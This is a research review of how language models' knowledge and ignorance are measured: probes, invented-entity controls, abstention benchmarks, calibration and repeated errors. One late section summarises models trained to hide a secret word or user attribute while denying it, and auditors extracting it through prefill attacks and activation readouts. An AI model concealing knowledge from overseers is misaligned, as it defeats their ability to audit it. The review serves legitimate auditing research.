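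The stability of a believed statement P is the share of conditions x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold. The conditions are all other statements that the probe labels "true" or "neither". To estimate the probability, Dies and colleagues run a sentence of the form "Given x, P" through the model and read its activations with another three-way probe. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe counts as believed, so a single borderline statement can set it as low as a third.

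They applied this to 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The probability of "true" for P alone explained between 39% and 47% of the variation between statements. The models partly shared the remaining variation, since 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among statements that the models believed equally strongly, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

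If a probe reproduced its own training labels, every true statement would have a stability of 1. Dies and colleagues use a logic in which "Given x, P" is true whenever P is true and x is not false. Their stability calculation includes only conditions that the probe does not consider false, so the right label is always "true". A stability below 1 is therefore a departure from the labels, which may come from the model or from the probe. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations between models don't settle which, because they used the same statements and probing method for every model.

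The conversations are better evidence because the models' behaviour doesn't depend on the probe. The 36 settings still aren't independent, because every model was given the same statements.

The "neither" label matters here because much of what Dies and colleagues call suspended belief is the model's response to made-up names. If the probe sorts everything correctly, invented statements make up about 25% of the conditions for medicines, 39% for cities and 58% for words.

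### A strange name or a missing fact

Both studies assume that the "neither" signal reflects the absence of a fact, but strange names go with "neither" in every training example.

Probes trained without labels had a similar problem. Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to look for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite answers, as truth requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features also meet this requirement. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompts, such methods could separate the two words instead of true from false. Labels prevent this error only if nothing else in the data coincides with them.

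*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, ran its matched questions about invented and real entities through the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000) when tested on each question after training on all the others. A single attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, did equally well.

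A simpler signal, the length of the entity's input vector, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. The model looks up this vector before it computes anything. The invented names, such as Norlandia, also look obviously made up. At least part of the separation therefore reflects the names themselves, and a perfect score can't show whether the probe read anything more.

The preprint's best answer to this objection is a comparison among real entities. The same attention head separated obscure entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Both groups exist and their questions look alike, so the preprint concludes that the signal tracks how well the model knows an entity. This is good evidence that the head does not just detect nonsense words. But the model has also seen obscure names less often, and it may know the capital of Nauru despite having read little about the country.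 The result fits a signal for how familiar the name is at least as well as a signal for whether the model knows the fact.

### Detecting an invented entity and refusing to answer

Another experiment in the preprint used 100 fake items, half with obviously invented names and half that were plausible-sounding fabrications such as the Treaty of Valmora. Without any intervention, the model made up answers for about 70% of them. The probe's perfect score came from a different set, so the two figures don't show that the model fabricated answers about the same entities it had detected. They suggest that a signal in the activations can coexist with frequent fabrication.

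Further experiments in the preprint tested whether the model could be made to act on the signal. Pushing activations along the average difference between fake and real questions made it refuse less often. Pushing them along a direction built from cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals on 50 real questions. A feature that fires on unrecognised names had no effect when amplified by up to 50 times.

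The direction that detects fakes and the one that produces refusals are about 83 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.12). Unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Rotating the steering direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised the refusal rate to 73% and 60% on two new sets of fake items, while the model refused about one of 55 real questions. The preprint tests and rejects the idea of using the angle to predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

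A model can have a high false-knowledge rate on known-unknown controls when asked and a low one when probed, so testing one method doesn't show how reliable the other is.

### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of this kind with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. The entities were real athletes, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features fired on known entities of all four kinds, and others on unknown ones.

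In the chat version of the model, adding an unknown-entity feature made the model refuse questions about entities it knew. Adding a known-entity feature made it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Amplifying such a feature did nothing in the Alomana experiment, which seems to conflict with these results. The feature in that experiment comes from layer 22 of 26, where little computation remains for it to influence, whereas the most general features in the earlier study came from the middle layers.

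Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features lead to an answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that make the model decline to answer are active by default, and features for recognised names suppress them. Michael Batkin is an invented person, so the model declines to say what sport he plays. When the researchers suppressed the features that make it decline, it answered that he plays chess.

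A real name can cause the same error without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he hadn't written. They attribute this to the familiar name switching off the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. An invented name can't trigger this error because it isn't familiar.

Separating familiarity from knowledge therefore takes four kinds of item, most of which earlier sections have already described.

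| | The model knows the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Ordinary positive control | Later event involving a well-known person |
| Unfamiliar name | Invented person whose facts researchers taught the model | Invented person whose facts they withheld |

A probe should separate the columns if it detects knowledge and the rows if it detects familiarity. Training on thousands of texts about the taught people also makes their names familiar, so the researchers could add a group whose names appear in the training texts as often but without the facts in question. For the later events, they would need to check, as Kazei did, that the probe is not just reacting to a date.

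Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors about familiar subjects in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. They found that when a model's wrong answer draws on what it has stored about the subject, its internal states overlap with those behind correct answers. When the answer has little connection to the subject, the states form a separate cluster, which makes the error detectable. They conclude that the activations reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. If that holds generally, a probe's false-knowledge rate will be lower on invented names than on missing facts about famous people, possibly by a wide margin.

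## What the controls show when the model is asked directly

Researchers need access to a model's activations to fit a probe, so for most commercial models they have to rely on what the model writes. They can ask a plain question, ask for a confidence rating, compare several answers to the same question, or press the model until it answers.

A model can answer a plain question falsely even when the prompt allows it not to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. His birthday is in the autumn. This is not a strict control item, because Kalai is a real person and the date may have been in the training data, but the three answers conflict, so at most one could have come from knowledge.

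### Questions a model should decline

Two benchmarks from 2023, SelfAware and UnknownBench, tested whether models decline questions they cannot answer. A 2024 result made the problem look almost solved. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), a study of words like "probably", required statements that no model could judge. The researchers wrote sentences about people who exist only in the prompt, such as one claiming that somebody's boss owns a blue car. As a check, they asked four models seven times each whether each statement was true, false or unknown, and took the most frequent answer. GPT-4 answered "Unknown" for all 110 statements, GPT-4o for 109, Gemini for 100 and ChatGPT for 99. GPT-4 also judged all 30 true general-knowledge statements and 28 of 30 false ones correctly, so it wasn't answering "Unknown" to everything.

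These controls were easy because the prompt listed "Unknown" among the answers and a question about a stranger's boss resembles nothing a model has stored. An open question about a plausible name gives neither cue, and the small Gemma model in the Alomana experiments usually made up an answer to such questions.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests open questions of this kind. One example asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, which a model describes as known for its collection of novels. The benchmark measures the false acceptance rate, the share of invented names that a model treats as real, which is close to a false-knowledge rate. To avoid leaks, it generates new questions for every run. It also includes questions written from Wikipedia, which a model should answer without refusing. These are weak positive controls, because a model may have been trained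 on a Wikipedia page without retaining the fact.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six scenarios, some of which don't test what a model knows.

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Usable as a control item? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | Yes |
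| Stale | The answer may have changed since the training data ended | Yes, if the date of the change is right |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Only if the model cannot know about the thing it names |
| Underspecified context | The text leaves out a necessary detail | No, it tests careful reading |
| Underspecified intent | The question is ambiguous | No |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | No |

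The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It ranged from nearly 100% on a small set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same rate. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in the two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with their ordinary counterparts. These models often invented the missing details, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't say so. Researchers can therefore get different false-knowledge rates from the same response, depending on whether they score the reasoning or the final answer.

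A small language model labeled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabels abstentions and other responses at the same rate, a model that abstains on 10% of the questions will appear to abstain on 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12, or about 20%. The correction formula for a detector's errors applies here too. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and current ones may abstain more.

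### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. They compare this with an apparently easier task, telling valid statements from plausible false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Tested on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, this classifier will have some error rate. They prove that

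share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability they have in the training text. They argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small.

Birthdays are an example. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so for people missing from the training data the classifier can hardly beat chance and its error rate is close to a half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The bound is then close to 1, and nearly every birthday the model produces for these people will be false.

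The same reasoning applies to facts the model has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. This follows from a statistical rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many items appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and escapes the bound, because its probabilities are nothing like those of the training text and δ is large. Post-training could in principle move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong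 answer cost *w* points, guessing would earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

which is positive only when *p* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues would therefore rather change the scoring of the main benchmarks than add new tests for made-up answers.

This is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, but AbstentionBench offers some support. It compared copies of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released from each stage of post-training, and found that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. Another possible explanation is that problems with verifiable answers always have an answer, so a model trained on them may learn to expect one, whatever the penalty for abstaining.

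### Answering often and sounding sure

Whether a model answers a control item and how confident it claims to be are separate measurements. Suppose two models each face 100 control items. One answers 90 of them with a stated confidence of about 20%, and the other answers only 10, each with a stated confidence of 99%. Their false-knowledge rates are 90% and 10% if every answer counts, but 0% and 10% if only answers with a stated confidence above 80% count, so the second model then has the higher rate. A report should give both the share of items answered and the stated confidence for those items.

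Control items also test whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers that it rates at 70%. A model can answer control items correctly only by guessing, so its average stated confidence on them should match the guess rate. If it averages 60% on questions with a guess rate of 5%, it is overconfident by 55 points. Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on control items. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work in which larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities when prompted the right way, but also several studies in which stated uncertainty performed and generalised poorly.

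Confidence expressed in words is harder to score, particularly when another language model scores it. Belem and colleagues gave models sentences in which a named speaker calls something "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. Whether the statement is true should not affect the rating, but the six models that agreed best with people gave ratings 7 points lower, out of 100, when it was false, a much larger difference than people showed. A recent model grading an older model's answers about later events may know what happened, and so may read the same "probably" as firmer in a correct answer than in a wrong one. Scoring with a fixed list of hedging words avoids this problem.

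### Errors that repeat

The three different birthdays were a useful warning, and many detection methods rely on disagreement between samples. As with the verbalizers, the warning disappears when a model has a default answer. Suppose a filter accepts an answer when at least eight of ten samples agree. It will almost never accept one from a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten possibilities. But if a model gives one answer 90% of the time, the filter will accept that answer 93% of the time, whether or not it is right.

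*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors are at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones, while errors that vary between samples become much rarer. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes larger models make, and all four types of detection method in the study had trouble detecting them. The paper proposes also using the hidden states of a second model, which often makes different mistakes. That may help less with control items, because two models trained on similar text can share a default, such as placing Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan.

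Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If the model's first answer is wrong but any version produces the right one, they conclude that the model has access to the knowledge and call the error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If no version produces the right answer but at least one expresses uncertainty, they don't count it as a hallucination. Labels from about ten paraphrases largely agreed with those from all 30.

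Control items would show how often luck produces the first label. At a guess rate of 5%, at least one of 30 independent attempts will be right 79% of the time. Answers to paraphrases resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower, though not zero. Among questions that Kim and colleagues labelled semantic illusions, the median share of paraphrases answered correctly was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model guessing among seven equally likely answers would do about as well. The researchers checked that the paraphrases gave away almost nothing about the answer, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. Their rule for uncertainty errs the other way, since a model that answers a control question confidently in every version but one counts as admitting ignorance.

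In their comparison of 14 existing methods, the detection methods flagged responses that openly expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. If a control set contains many answers like "I'm not sure", a detector can therefore score well by flagging uncertainty that any reader could see. The test is harder, and more useful, on the control items that the model answered confidently.

### Models that keep a secret

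Pressing a model for an answer makes sense when it may deny knowledge that still affects what it writes, as the ratings of real products and their invented twins suggested. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide knowledge in this way, then tested whether a smaller language model, the auditor, could name the secret. In the Taboo setting, Gemma 2 9B gives hints about one word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but refuses to say it. In the User Gender setting, one copy of Gemma answers as if the user were female and another as if the user were male, and both deny knowing the user's gender. In a third setting, Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction that it won't reveal.

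On ordinary prompts, the auditor saw one exchange with the model, sometimes with a readout from its activations. One readout, the logit lens, lists the words a middle layer favours as the next word. Another describes the most active features in a sparse autoencoder. As a control, the team took the same readouts from the original Gemma, which never learned the secret. The table shows how often the auditor was right.

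| What the auditor saw | Taboo | User Gender |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Plus logit-lens words from the secret-keeping model | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Plus logit-lens words from the original model | 19.4% | 51.5% |
| Plus feature descriptions from the secret-keeping model | 62.4% | 85.4% |
| Plus feature descriptions from the original model | 19.0% | 50.0% |

This is good evidence that the useful readouts came from what the model learned in the extra training. But it isn't an audit of a model without a secret. The scores for the exchange alone are identical in both conditions, so the auditor apparently saw the same hints from the secret-keeping model each time. Cywiński and colleagues report no such control for the methods that press the model.

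Those methods worked best in the User Gender setting. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "The gender I've concluded for you is:", and the model completes it. On direct demands for the secret, this raised the auditor's success from 50.5% to 95.5%. Having the model write the user's next message instead gave 97.7%. Always naming the same gender cannot explain these results, because it would score 50% when averaged over the "female" and "male" copies.

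The original Gemma, which has nothing to hide, would probably complete the sentence with a gender too. The auditor is told that a secret exists and must reply with only a guess, so it would name a secret for every model it examined, which makes its false-knowledge rate 100% by design. If 10 out of 100 models had a secret, a method that always names one, and names the right one for 95% of the models that have one, would produce 100 reports, of which nine or ten would be right.

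The Taboo results show that pressing a model can produce a wrong answer even when it has a real secret. Prefilling raised the auditor's success only from 1.1% to 4.3%. The model rarely refused, but it often named a wrong word, such as "secret". Success improved greatly when the team combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed only the English word.

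The result also depends on the prefill's wording. Across ten prefills tested for User Gender, success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and five were at or below 53.3%, about chance. The team could pick the best one because it knew the secrets, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not.

A proper no-secret control would let the auditor answer that there is no secret, and would use a secret-free model that otherwise resembles the secret-keeping one. The original Gemma doesn't meet the second requirement because it wasn't trained to refuse questions about a secret. For Taboo, a closer match would be a copy with the same refusal training that gives hints about a different word in every conversation. For User Gender, it would be a copy trained on an equal mix of "female" and "male" answers. The method's false-knowledge rate would be the share of these copies for which the auditor still names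 a secret.

### Denying events that happened

Models can also make the opposite error and confidently deny that something real exists, as Qwen3-1.7B did with Ridley Scott's *Gladiator* sequel, which came out after the model's training cutoff. The same denial would have been correct if researchers had invented the film for the test. A model that denies the existence of everything unfamiliar will therefore get a perfect score on invented entities, and only questions about later events will show that it treats a gap in its knowledge as proof that something doesn't exist.

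How researchers count denials can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about later events and makes up 30 answers, abstains on 45 questions and denies 25 of the events. Its false-knowledge rate is 30% if denials count as abstentions and 55% if they count as claims to know. A separate column for denials is clearer. A reply that no such film existed as of 2023 belongs with the abstentions, because it was true on that date.

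A model that denies every statement in a true-or-false test will score high if most of the statements are false, and that score could be mistaken for evidence of contamination. Using equal numbers of true and false statements removes this effect. Habitual denial can also hide real contamination, as refusals can near the cutoff, because a model that has read about an event may still deny it.

Benchmarks disagree about the related case of outdated answers. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with training data ending in September 2023 that says the most recent Summer Olympics were the Tokyo Games. They don't count this as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues expect a model to abstain when the answer has changed since its cutoff, so under their rule the same reply would count as a failure. Figures from the two benchmarks therefore aren't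 comparable on such questions.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers a way to measure doubt directly. The researchers ask whether a thing is real or fictional, begin the model's answer with "It is", and read the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

One study matches each fictional entity with a real one of the same type, such as a river with a river, and subtracts the average p of the fictional entities from that of the real ones. This cancels out a general preference for the word "real". But the difference can shrink because the model gives real entities a lower p or because it gives fictional ones a higher p, so the study reports both averages. The average for real entities stayed between 0.946 and 0.963 for every model.

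The same measure would work for later events if researchers compared familiar films, films released after the cutoff and invented films. Hypothetical averages might be 0.95, 0.30 and 0.28. The last two are nearly equal, as they should be if the model has no information about the new films. But 0.30 also means the model tends to call the new films fictional, so many of its correct denials of invented films would come from that tendency.
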